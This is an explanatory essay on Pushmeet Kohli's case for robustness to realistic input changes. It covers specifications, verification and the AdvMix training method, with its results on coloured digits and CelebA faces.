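# Pushmeet Kohli on robustness to realistic changes in the input

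## Why robustness to small pixel changes is not enough

In machine learning, robustness means that a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change. A classifier that recognises a bus at noon should also recognise it at dusk, or in a photograph from a different camera. Much of the research has dealt with the narrower problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too faintly to see, so that the model fails. Pushmeet Kohli and his co-authors worked on that problem too, and they argued that researchers should apply the same methods to changes that happen in the world.

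Kohli is Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where he founded and leads the AI for science unit, according to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* page. In 2019 he also led DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, seven researchers who developed ways to find failures in neural networks, train networks to avoid them, and prove that specified kinds of failure could not occur.

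### What a norm bound covers

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels on a side has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 × 3), each between 0 and 255. A norm-bounded perturbation is any change to that list whose size, measured by a fixed mathematical distance, stays within a limit ε. The most common distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets each number move up or down by up to 8 on the original scale, independently of the others.

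Changes much smaller than that can cause a classifier to make mistakes. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a post on DeepMind's site, shows a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, about two steps out of 255, makes the same classifier label the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

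The standard defence is adversarial training. Nominal training, the ordinary kind, picks the network's parameters θ to minimise the average error on unmodified data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst errors instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For an image x with correct label y, the formula's inner maximum finds the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss L, which measures how wrong the network f is. The outer minimum then adjusts θ to reduce the expected value of that highest loss over the data.

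Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient ascent. They start from the original image and compute the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss. They take a small step in that direction, then move any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit (the "projection"). They repeat this some number of times and train the network on the result.

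Adding 40 to every pixel value in the photograph of the bus makes the picture brighter, but it still shows a bus. The ℓ∞ distance is 40/255, five times the limit, so a guarantee that holds within 8/255 covers only the first fifth of the brightening. Sliding the picture sideways by one pixel is an even larger change by this measure, because a value jumps by the full 255 wherever black meets white.

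Raising ε to 40/255 would not help, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Suppose the bus has a brightness of 140 and the street behind it 60. A perturbation within the new limit could darken the bus by 40 and lighten the street by 40, making both 100 and the bus invisible. A network that met the enlarged requirement would have to answer "bus" to a blank grey picture. The set of allowed changes has the wrong shape, and no choice of ε can fix that. The changes that matter here are semantic variations, which may alter many pixels by a lot in a coordinated way but leave the correct answer the same.

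Nominal training also favours any feature that predicts the label in the training data, even if that link is a spurious correlation, one that doesn't hold elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the training levels always had the coin at the far right. The agent, a program that learned by trial and error from rewards, learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Moving the coin created a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. More varied training levels reduced the problem.

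Adversarial training inside a small ε does little about this. Suppose every training photograph of a bus shows it in daylight. Every image within 8/255 of those photographs also shows daylight, so the search never produces a bus at dusk, and training never penalizes the network for treating brightness as evidence of a bus. The search can still usefully remove the network's reliance on cues so faint that a change of 8/255 per pixel erases them, but a change that small can't erase daylight.

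### Kohli's argument about specifications

Kohli's own argument starts with the more basic question of how much a machine can learn from a data set. The DeepMind post from March 2019 uses a definition from software engineering, in which a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the system's specification, or intended functionality. For a neural network, a specification is a stated property that should hold between inputs and outputs, beyond fitting the training examples. The usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another measures average performance but doesn't show whether the network has that property.

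He developed the point in a June 2019 podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Programmers used to specify how a machine should do a task. In supervised learning, they give it pairs of inputs and correct outputs and leave the method to the machine. Kohli called those pairs a partial specification. They fix the answer only for the examples, and a great many different functions fit those examples. A model with a high score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has therefore solved ImageNet, but it may not have solved image recognition. Kohli thought the field had not done enough to work out how to tell whether a model has done so.

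Kohli used the word "car" as an illustration. If you tell someone that a car has four wheels and drives, they may point at a child's four-wheeled scooter. You can correct them by adding that a car is bigger and that people sit inside it, because you both already understand size and sitting. A machine gets only more example pairs, which Kohli considered a very poor form of teaching.

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether it would be possible to verify the safety of machine learning systems by mathematical proof. Kohli thought it more pertinent to ask whether people could say what they wanted from the system, since "you can only verify what you can specify". He described specifications of increasing difficulty. Checking that a model reproduces its training examples is trivial. It is harder to check that the output stays the same, or changes in a specific way, when someone perturbs or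 transforms the input, and his group was making progress on this second kind. He left open what richer properties people might want to specify in future. Brightening an image by 40 is a transformation of the second kind, and it is easy to specify, but the norm bound does not include it.

The point has held up in ordinary software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that AI now does much of the work of writing proofs about code, and that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. The post comes from a company that sells verification and so has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is what one would expect if Kohli's argument is right.

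Kohli argued that we can't dismiss odd failures by assuming nobody will ever run into them. He drew on computer security, where that assumption has often been wrong. He spoke of "nature versus adversary", meaning that either may trigger the bug, and the system's owner suffers the consequences in both cases. I think this distinction supports his case more strongly than he made explicit.

 

An attacker can compute a pattern of two-step pixel changes that makes a classifier label a sloth as a race car. That pattern will seldom arise by chance, but dusk, dirty lenses and new scanners change images all the time. A test confined to small perturbations covers one kind of attacker and misses most of these ordinary changes.

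Wiblin suggested changing the environment or the question to see whether a machine had really grasped a concept. Kohli agreed and called this testing generalisation "under interventions", which means changing something on purpose and seeing whether the model still works. He also recommended a version anyone can try, which is to draw a four that twenty people would accept as a four but the classifier rejects. Such a drawing is an adversarial example, however much its pixels differ from those of any training image.

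Kohli and his co-authors had already asked the field for the same thing in the DeepMind post. They listed "broadening the scope of adversarial examples" as a direction for future work because most work so far had concerned small perturbations, typically of images. They wrote that they had begun to explore specifications for properties that matter directly in the real world.

### Mazes, pendulums and sums

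Some of the group's evidence comes from *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett, Kohli and colleagues, which studied agents navigating 3D mazes from a first-person view. Agents had recently matched humans on this task on average. The researchers searched over the structure of the computer-generated mazes for layouts on which the agent did badly. They found mazes where it failed to reach the goal, and some of these were surprisingly simple. According to the DeepMind post, random sampling almost never turned up a maze with a high probability of failure, and the mazes found by the search remained hard for the agent even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

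Random testing can miss this. Suppose one maze in 100,000 defeats the agent. A tester who draws 10,000 mazes at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), also co-authored by Kohli, addressed how to find such rare cases more efficiently. One of its techniques was to use the agent's past experience to learn a function that predicts which situations are likely to end in failure, and to concentrate the tests there. The DeepMind post reports that the tests then found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or might have been missed entirely.

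The search in the maze study moved walls, a change that no limit on pixel values could describe, yet every maze it produced was a legitimate instance of the task. The failures also transferred between agents, even those with quite different architectures, which suggests that they came from something common to the agents' training rather than a quirk of one network. The study is weaker as evidence about everyday use. If an agent's mazes come from the same generator as its training mazes, those that cause failures will be very rare. The danger is greater when the mazes come from somewhere else, and a person might well build a simple maze with few walls.

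Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, again including Kohli, allowed much richer requirements on a network's output in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019). Earlier verification work mostly checked whether the label stayed the same. Qin and colleagues wrote a specification as a function F of the network's input x and output y, and required that F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in a chosen set. The paper works through three such specifications.

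- **Meaning of labels.** Confusing a dog with a cat may be acceptable to a self-driving car, but confusing a tree with another car is not. The specification assigns a distance to each pair of labels and requires the expected distance between prediction and truth to stay below a threshold.
- **Physics.** A network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum should never predict a next state with more energy than the present one.
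- **Sums.** If a system reads handwritten amounts and adds them up, what matters is the error in the total.

To see the effect of the first of these, suppose a picture shows a hamster and the distance is 1 from hamster to mouse and 4 from hamster to truck. A network that assigns 60% to hamster, 35% to mouse and 5% to truck has an expected distance of 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. A second network that swaps the figures for mouse and truck has an expected distance of 0.05 + 1.40 = 1.45. Both networks give the right label with the same confidence, but only the first has an expected distance below a threshold of 1.

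To prove such properties, Qin and colleagues replace the curved functions in the problem with simpler convex regions that contain them. A computer can then efficiently find the largest possible violation over those regions, and if it is below zero, no real violation exists. However, the paper still uses familiar sets of inputs. Its label and digit specifications concern small adversarial perturbations, so they do not cover the hamster at dusk.

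### What norm bounds are good for

Researchers had good reasons to keep those sets. An ε-ball, the set of all images within ε of the original, has an exact definition that needs no human judge, so two laboratories can compare results. It is also easy to search, because the projection step only has to clip each pixel to its permitted range. Finally, it is possible to prove that a network is robust throughout the ball, which a failed search for adversarial images cannot do. Qin and colleagues point out that gradient methods may miss the worst point, which can make an unsafe network look safe. Kohli and colleagues report that many models which looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

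One method the group used to prove robustness is interval bound propagation. It gives every pixel a lowest and a highest permitted value, so that a single box contains the infinitely many allowed images. Kohli compared this to a room, which contains infinitely many points but is bounded by four walls, a floor and a ceiling. The method then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no image in the box can change the answer. The bounds may be too loose to prove this even when it is true, but any proof they do give is valid. Training with them lowered the provable error rate, which no adversary could exceed, below the previous best on two standard image collections.

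The post calls small perturbations "an excellent testbed" for these methods, which seems right. A network that fails when no pixel has changed by more than two steps has a real defect, however well it handles realistic changes such as dusk lighting. It is reasonable to require networks to pass this test, but robustness work should not stop there.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a similar view of the methods when Wiblin asked him about Kohli's interview, an exchange Bensinger (2019) posted as *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. He was enthusiastic about adversarial testing, adversarial training and verification, and wanted people to learn how to apply them to "richer kinds of specifications". He also said a basic limit is that the adversary "isn't going to think of everything". Verification partly addresses that limit, but it needs a written description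 of what to verify. Rohin Shah, commenting on the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that anyone could supply one for long-term AI safety, though he guessed it was possible for something like traffic lights. Kohli and his co-authors had listed learning specifications from partial human guidance as an open problem, so the disagreement is mostly about how hard that problem is.

Images pose a milder version of the same difficulty. A search for the worst case needs a set of possible changes to search. Brightening is an easy case because a single number describes it, but nobody has a formula for all the ways light can fall on a face or a person can write a four. Adversarial mixing (AdvMix), a 2020 method from a paper led by Sven Gowal and Chongli Qin and co-authored by Kohli, takes that set from a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images.

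## How adversarial mixing finds harmful realistic changes

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, kept the structure of adversarial training but replaced the set of changes that it searches. They presented the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2020. Training minimises what they call the semantic adversarial risk:

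$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here t is a transformation of the image x, and 𝒯 is the set of transformations that should not change the answer. Recolouring a handwritten digit belongs in 𝒯, because a red 7 and a green 7 are both sevens. If 𝒯 contained only pixel changes smaller than ε, the formula would describe ordinary adversarial training.

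### Splitting the latents

To cover larger changes, AdvMix defines 𝒯 through its generative model. Suppose a decoder, dec, produces an image from latents that come in two parts. The label part, z∥, may determine the correct answer, and the free part, z⊥, does not. To vary an image harmlessly, keep z∥ and swap z⊥ for any other permitted value. 𝒯 is then the set of all such swaps, and the inner maximum becomes a search over free parts:

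$$\max_{\tilde z_\perp \in \mathcal{Z}_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\, y\big)$$

This only works if the swap really does preserve the answer. Gowal and colleagues state that requirement as a conditional independence:

$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

In words, someone who knows z∥ learns nothing more about the label from z⊥, which rules out any label that depends on z⊥. If z⊥ controls colour, the method suits the question "is this person smiling?" but not "does this person have red hair?", because a swap could turn the hair blond while the training label stayed "red".

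The assumption allows z⊥ to correlate with the label, which is why the method can target spurious correlations. For example, if every 7 in a training set is green, colour predicts the digit. But someone who can already see the shape learns nothing more about the digit from its colour, so the equation still holds.

The equation can fail when z∥ doesn't fully determine the label. Suppose a half-smile could be labeled either way, and people smile more often in flash photographs. The flash is then real evidence about the label of a half-smiling face, so the equation fails for that face. Training on both lighting conditions with the same label teaches the classifier to ignore this evidence. Most people would want a smile detector to ignore it, but that is a choice about what evidence the detector may use.

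### Coarse and fine styles in StyleGAN

The team used StyleGAN as the decoder. Karras, Laine and Aila introduced this image generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN's generator works in two stages.

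The mapping stage converts 512 random numbers into 512 others through eight layers. Karras and colleagues added it because random inputs have to produce features as often as they appear in the training data. If the data contain no long-haired men, the input space has to bend so that no input produces one, and a straight move through a bent space changes several features at once. The converted numbers don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can straighten their space. AdvMix uses these converted numbers as its latents.

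The synthesis stage starts every image from the same learned 4 × 4 grid and doubles the resolution until it reaches 1024 × 1024, with two layers at each of the nine resolutions. At each of these 18 layers, the network rescales its internal feature maps to a standard mean and variance, then stretches and shifts them by amounts computed from the latents. The rescaling erases the statistics that earlier layers set, so each layer's "style" controls one step of the synthesis before the next layer's style replaces it.

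Nothing requires all the layers to receive the same latents. In style mixing, the layers up to some resolution get the latents of image A and the rest get those of image B. On faces, Karras and colleagues found that different resolutions control different features:

- **4 to 8 pixels:** pose, general hair style, face shape and glasses.
- **16 to 32 pixels:** smaller facial features, and whether the eyes are open.
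- **64 to 1024 pixels:** mainly the colour scheme and fine texture.

They also trained the generator for mixing by using two sets of latents for some of its training images. Mixtures of two latents scored 8.22 without this training and 5.11 when 90% of the training images were mixtures, on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

AdvMix treats the coarse layers as the label part and the fine layers as the free part. For faces, Gowal and colleagues describe the fine part as the layers from 128 to 1024 pixels, but the code in their appendix splits the layers after the eighth, which would put the 64-pixel layers in the fine part too. Either way, they shrink the faces to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying them, which probably removes most of the skin texture and leaves colour and tone as the main things the search can change.

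### Finding the latents of a real photograph

The classifier's training photographs did not come from StyleGAN, so the team first needed latents that reproduce each of them. Their Algorithm 1 starts from the average latents and generates an image. It then compares the image with the photograph and adjusts the latents to reduce the difference, repeating this for 2,000 steps in the published code. Each of StyleGAN's 18 layers gets its own row of 512 numbers, and the algorithm can adjust each row separately.

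The comparison covers both the images' pixels and the activations they produce inside VGG-16, a network already trained to classify images. Those activations respond to edges, textures and shapes, so they give useful guidance even when the pixels don't line up exactly. The team computes the latents once per data set and stores them.

A good reconstruction isn't enough, because many different latents can produce the same image. The algorithm might get the mouth slightly wrong in the coarse rows and repair it in the fine ones. The face would look right, but swapping the fine rows would also change the mouth.

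The mixing loss discourages this. At every step, the algorithm also replaces the fine rows with random ones, generates the mixed face, and penalises any difference between its VGG activations and those of the photograph, at a fifth of the normal weight. It doesn't compare pixels, because the mixed face should have different colours. The penalty encourages the algorithm to store in the coarse rows whatever must survive a swap of the fine rows. It doesn't guarantee that the label survives, and the evidence that the label does survive is a set of example faces that look plausible.

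### Searching for the most damaging style

Algorithm 2 takes a photograph's stored latents and looks for a fine style that makes the current classifier fail:

1. Draw a random input, pass it through the mapping stage, and keep only the fine rows.
2. Join them to the photograph's coarse rows, generate the image, and compute the classifier's loss on the original label.
3. Move each number in the fine rows by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the loss.
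4. If any number is now more than 0.03 from its value in step 1, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from a new random draw.

For each image, the code uses five draws of seven gradient steps in training (35 steps in total) and ten draws of 20 steps in evaluation (200 in total). Every step runs both the generator and the classifier. The written algorithm can stop at the first misclassified image and returns the original if it finds none, but the code keeps the image with the highest loss, whether or not it is misclassified. The training code then updates the classifier on this image, using the original label.

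Suppose a photograph shows a woman with her mouth closed in dim light, and the classifier gives "smiling" a probability of 20%. The correct label is "not smiling", so the loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22. Algorithm 1 has already stored her 18 rows. The first random style mutes the colours, and the probability of "smiling" falls to 15%. The second makes the picture look as bright as a flash photograph, which raises the probability to 44% and the loss to 0.58. Gradient ascent from there brightens her skin a little more and reddens her cheeks. After seven steps the probability is 55% and the loss is 0.80. Her mouth is still closed, but the classifier now labels her as smiling. Training on this picture with the label "not smiling" makes the classifier rely less on brightness.

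Those percentages are invented, but Gowal and colleagues did find changes of this kind. They ran the search on five generated faces that a nominally trained detector had labelled "not smiling", and it flipped the label for four of them. Brighter skin and rosy cheeks tended to push the detector towards "smiling". The team attributes this to the altered pictures looking like flash photographs, in which people smile more often.

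### The norm bound returns

Step 4 is the same kind of projection that pixel-based adversarial training uses, but it is much less restrictive when applied to latents, because a small move in the latents can change thousands of pixels together, as a change of lighting does. It still makes the search local. Under the theory, z⊥ can be any fine style that the generator would typically produce, but the algorithm explores only five small boxes around five random styles. Optimising through the mapping stage could have removed the need for boxes, but the team considered that inefficient.

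Seven steps of 0.005 add up to 0.035, just enough to reach the edge of a box. A large change, such as from dim light to a flash, therefore has to come mostly from the random draw, and the gradient steps then refine it.

This limits what we can conclude from a failed search. Suppose that for some face, 1% of random styles lie in a box containing an image that fools the classifier. Five draws would find such a box about 5% of the time, and ten draws about 10%. Training is more likely to find one because it draws new styles on every pass through the data. Over the 20 passes used for faces, 100 draws would give a 63% chance of at least one hit, if the classifier stayed the same. But for a test image, surviving ten draws is only weak evidence that no harmful style exists. Accuracy under perturbation can therefore overstate robustness, just as it can when attacks on pixels are weak.

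### Random mixing, mixup and invariant risk minimisation

RandMix leaves out the search. It joins one random fine style to the photograph's coarse rows and trains on the result. AdvMix makes several draws, adjusts each by gradient ascent, and keeps the worst. Comparing the two methods can't show whether the extra draws or the gradient steps matter. Testing a version with five draws and no gradient steps would help separate their effects.

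Mixup, a better-known method, averages the pixels of two images and their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% smiling face and 30% serious face gets the label 0.7 "smiling". AdvMix instead combines the coarse latents of one image with the fine latents of another, and keeps the first image's label. Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with 200 points in four clusters. AdvMix adds points inside the clusters, while mixup also fills the gaps between them, where real data would be unlikely. The researchers acknowledge that AdvMix has an advantage in this example because, unlike mixup, it receives the latents that generated the points.

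Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several labelled environments, such as photographs from different hospitals, and looks for a predictor that works in all of them. Gowal and colleagues describe its motivation as reducing the average loss in the worst environment. AdvMix instead chooses the worst style separately for each image. Suppose a classifier misclassifies one photograph only under flash and another only at dusk, and each error has a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.5 in either environment, but the semantic adversarial risk is 1, because the classifier gets each photograph wrong under one of the two kinds of lighting. AdvMix also doesn't require collecting data under different conditions, if the generator has learned the relevant variation.

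### Other generators, other sets of changes

Researchers had already used generators to attack classifiers. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) used a generator that takes the intended label as an input. They searched near a random starting latent for an image that fooled the target classifier while an extra classifier still gave the intended label. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that the extra classifier can't ensure that an image looks realistic to a person, so human judges have to check the results. AdvMix has no extra classifier and relies on the coarse rows to preserve the label. It also differs in training against large semantic changes. According to Gowal and colleagues, little or no earlier work had addressed robustness to such changes, and one earlier defence that used a generator kept each altered image close to the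 original.

Two groups soon proposed learning the set of changes from examples of the change itself. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, such as the same room under two lights. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator g that takes an image x and a short code z and produces a changed version of x. The permitted set is then

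$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

This set is also defined by a norm bound in a latent space, but the pairs make it possible to test the set. For a held-out pair, one can search for the code that best reproduces the changed image and measure the remaining error. Wong and Kolter also prove that training the autoencoder well enough keeps that error small. They criticise the StyleGAN approach because "it is not immediately obvious what this set will ultimately capture". The criticism is fair, since AdvMix searches whatever changes the fine layers control, and nobody chose those changes in advance. Wong and Kolter's approach, however, requires collecting pairs, which is easy for room lighting and harder for, say, the same street in sun and snow.

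*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) avoids the need for paired images by using two separate collections, for example road signs in clear weather and other signs in snow. A translation network learns to turn an image from one collection into a plausible member of the other, and a code of two to eight numbers controls the result, such as how heavy the snow is. Someone still has to choose the two collections, and so decides which change the classifier should ignore. The quality of the translation network also matters. When Robey and colleagues trained classifiers with snapshots of the network from different stages of its training, later snapshots gave more robust classifiers.

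They also compared gradient ascent on the code with a simpler search that draws several random codes and keeps the most damaging one. The random search generally gave higher accuracy on the shifted images, although gradient ascent did better in some cases. On house numbers that went from dark to bright, ten gradient steps gave 75.7% accuracy and ten random draws gave 82.6%. This suggests that much of AdvMix's benefit could come from choosing the worst of its five draws. The evidence is indirect, because the codes in these experiments had only two to eight numbers, and random draws cover that space far better than they cover the thousands of numbers in StyleGAN's fine rows.

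### Knowing which latents leave the label alone

The main objection to AdvMix is that it relies on separating variations that should affect the label from those that shouldn't. Gowal and colleagues write that finding a suitable disentangled representation is "rarely possible", because people don't always know which variations belong in which group. They assume that changing the fine layers won't alter the labels they test. This is reasonable for smiling, since changes in colour and texture don't alter the shape of a mouth. Readers can't judge the assumption for the other three face attributes, because the team withheld their names as sensitive. The paper lists adding make-up among the changes the method can produce, and a classifier meant to detect make-up would learn the wrong label from those images.

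One might hope for an algorithm that finds the right split from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data. A simple case shows why. Let s be the amount of smile and b the brightness, and let both be independent standard normal variables. Now define

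$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, and a generator that takes them as input can produce the same images with the same frequencies. But changing v alone changes both the smile and the brightness. An algorithm given only the images has no basis for choosing s and b over u and v. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors, whether or not they are normal.

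The same team trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the well-separated models without labels. They did not rule out separation in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. StyleGAN's design favours one kind of structure, because its layers sort changes by spatial scale. Scale helps when the label concerns shape and the unwanted variation concerns colour, but it has no general connection to what a label means.

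Later work got around the theorem by using extra information. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that, under certain assumptions, pairs of images that share some factors are enough for disentanglement if one knows how many factors changed, even without knowing which ones. Two nearby frames of a robot arm form such a pair, because some joints will have moved and others won't have.

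The result closest to AdvMix comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They also divide the latents into two blocks, content and style, and allow style to depend on content. They prove that training on pairs of views that differ only in style can recover the content block, up to an invertible re-encoding. AdvMix needs no finer separation. However, people design the crops, flips and colour changes that produce the pairs, which the researchers acknowledge is arguably a weak form of supervision.

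Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, do not need pairs. They define factors by their effects on the image, requiring that at every point a small change in one factor moves the pixels in a direction at right angles to the effect of every other factor. They prove that, under some further technical conditions, unlabelled images determine the factors, even when the factors are correlated, provided that every combination of their values can occur. When the factors are independent, the theorem allows at most one to be normally distributed, so it does not cover the smile and brightness example.

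Simon and colleagues mention hair length and gender as distinct factors that often go together. Even if an algorithm separated them perfectly, AdvMix would still need a person to say which factors are irrelevant to the task. Hair length, for example, is irrelevant to a smile detector but essential to a program that recommends haircuts.

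## What adversarial mixing achieved on digits and faces

Gowal and colleagues tested AdvMix on handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. They had coloured the digits themselves, so they knew which correlation was spurious, but they had to guess at any spurious correlations in the photographs.

### Coloured digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey. For training, the team gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own average colour and drew each image's colour from a normal distribution around that average. For testing, they coloured the digits uniformly at random. A network can do well in training by relying on colour, but colour doesn't help it identify the digits in the test. Widening the normal distribution weakens the link between colour and digit in training.

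RandMix and AdvMix beat nominal training, mixup and pixel-level adversarial training at every strength of the link, and their lead shrank as the link weakened. Pixel-level training did better than nominal training and mixup, because small changes to the pixels can shift a colour slightly.

RandMix did almost as well as AdvMix here, as one would expect when every colour is equally common. So the team made some colours rare by retraining the generator mostly on zeros. A random draw then seldom produced the colours of the other nine digits. RandMix fell from 99.11% to 97.63%, and AdvMix only from 99.19% to 98.79%. The team thinks the gap stayed small because every colour was a mixture of red, green and blue, so a network that learns to ignore some colours has partly learned to ignore the others.

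A harsher version allowed only pure red, green and blue and replaced the network with a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted pixel values.

| Digits used to train the generator | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

If each generator reproduces colours as often as they appeared in its training data, the last one turns about one image in 1,000 green or blue under RandMix. AdvMix draws five times per image, which raises that to about one in 200 before any gradient step. With the 99% red generator, RandMix turned about one in 100 green or blue and scored 83.18%, so the extra draws alone might account for a good part of AdvMix's improvement over 53.56%. They don't easily explain why AdvMix's accuracy hardly changed across the three generators, so the gradient steps probably turned some red digits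 green or blue too.

With the unbiased generator, the search lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. The team suggests this is because adversarial training can be unstable. Random draws take less computation and may work better when the generator often produces the harmful variants, while the search is more useful when the generator rarely produces them. With real photographs, it is rarely clear which case applies, so it makes sense to try both methods.

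### Faces

CelebA is a large public collection of celebrity photographs, each with forty yes-or-no labels. The team used the photographs unaltered, along with a StyleGAN that others had already trained, and trained a small five-layer network on each of four labels. One label was smiling; the other three are unnamed in the paper, and the numbering runs from easier to harder.

Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under perturbation. CutMix, an ordinary augmentation method, replaces part of one image with part of another.

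| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 96.49 / 40.35 | 90.22 / 18.60 | 83.52 / 3.31 | 78.05 / 0.23 |
| CutMix | 97.18 / 32.86 | 90.88 / 15.46 | 85.67 / 1.47 | 78.50 / 0.19 |
| Pixel-level, 4/255 | 95.34 / 48.91 | 91.11 / 60.93 | 81.43 / 52.92 | 76.61 / 9.74 |
| RandMix | 96.70 / 39.41 | 90.36 / 23.51 | 84.49 / 3.19 | 76.41 / 0.42 |
| AdvMix | 97.56 / 84.29 | 92.29 / 74.55 | 85.65 / 69.55 | 79.47 / 47.95 |

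The paper's abstract reports that AdvMix cut the error rate of a smile detector by 21%. This is a relative reduction, as clean accuracy rose from 90.22% to 92.29% and the error rate fell from 9.78% to 7.71%. The same calculation gives reductions of 30% for attribute 1, 13% for attribute 3 and 6% for attribute 4. Accuracy rose by between one and just over two percentage points in all four cases.

The paper gives one figure for each method and attribute, without error bars. If the team used CelebA's standard test set of about 20,000 photographs, the standard error on the difference between two smile detectors is at most about 0.3 points, so luck in the choice of test photographs can't explain a gain of 2.07 points. Luck in training might explain some of it, because a network's accuracy varies slightly with its random starting point, and the paper doesn't show by how much. CutMix and AdvMix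 are effectively tied on attribute 3, where CutMix leads by 0.02 points, or about four photographs.

It is unclear why clean accuracy rose. Gowal and colleagues suspect that CelebA's training and test photographs differ slightly in colour and tone, and that AdvMix overcomes this shift by seeking out difficult variations, but they did not measure the shift. CutMix also improved on nominal training for all four attributes, although it has no generator and no way to identify which variations are harmless. Some of AdvMix's gain may therefore come from extra variety, which could help a small network whatever its source. AdvMix still beat CutMix by 0.4 to 1.4 points on three of the four attributes.

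### What the robustness figures measure

To measure accuracy under perturbation, the team ran AdvMix's own search on every test photograph and counted the photograph as wrong if the classifier got any variant wrong. The nominally trained smile detector scored 18.60%, and the one trained with AdvMix scored 74.55%. The RandMix detector, trained on random variants from the same generator, scored only 23.51%, so training on random variants gave almost no protection against variants found by search.

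On attribute 4, AdvMix kept 47.95% accuracy under perturbation, a big improvement on the 0.23% from nominal training. But a useless program that gave every photograph the more common of the two labels would do better. It would be right at least half the time, and no change to the image could alter its answer. AdvMix was therefore far from solving the harder cases. The example also shows why accuracy under perturbation means little without clean accuracy beside it.

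AdvMix also had an advantage in this test, which used the same generator as its training and a longer version of the same search. Of the other methods, only RandMix had trained on the generator's images. The result is good evidence that the training did what the team designed it to do, but much weaker evidence about robustness "in the wild", the phrase used in the paper's title. A second generator would have made the test fairer, and photographs of the same people under different lights would have been better still.

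Pixel-level adversarial training did surprisingly well on this test. Its smile detector was trained without the generator and on changes no larger than 4/255 per pixel, yet it kept 60.93% accuracy, which gave it three quarters of AdvMix's improvement over nominal training. On attribute 3, pixel-level training at 8/255 kept 62.71% accuracy and achieved 90% of AdvMix's improvement. Small perturbations do leave out most realistic changes, but training against them evidently taught these networks something broader. Perhaps they learned to rely on strong features, such as the shape of the mouth, that a change of tone doesn't disturb. On attributes 1 and 4, however, training at 4/255 achieved only about a fifth of AdvMix's improvement.

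The search also showed that brighter skin and rosy cheeks raised the nominal detector's "smiling" score. The team's flash-photography explanation is plausible but rests on looking at five generated faces. Nobody checked whether smiling people in CelebA have brighter skin. Whatever the cause, a detector whose score depends on skin brightness may well make different mistakes for people with different skin tones.

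### Accuracy and robustness

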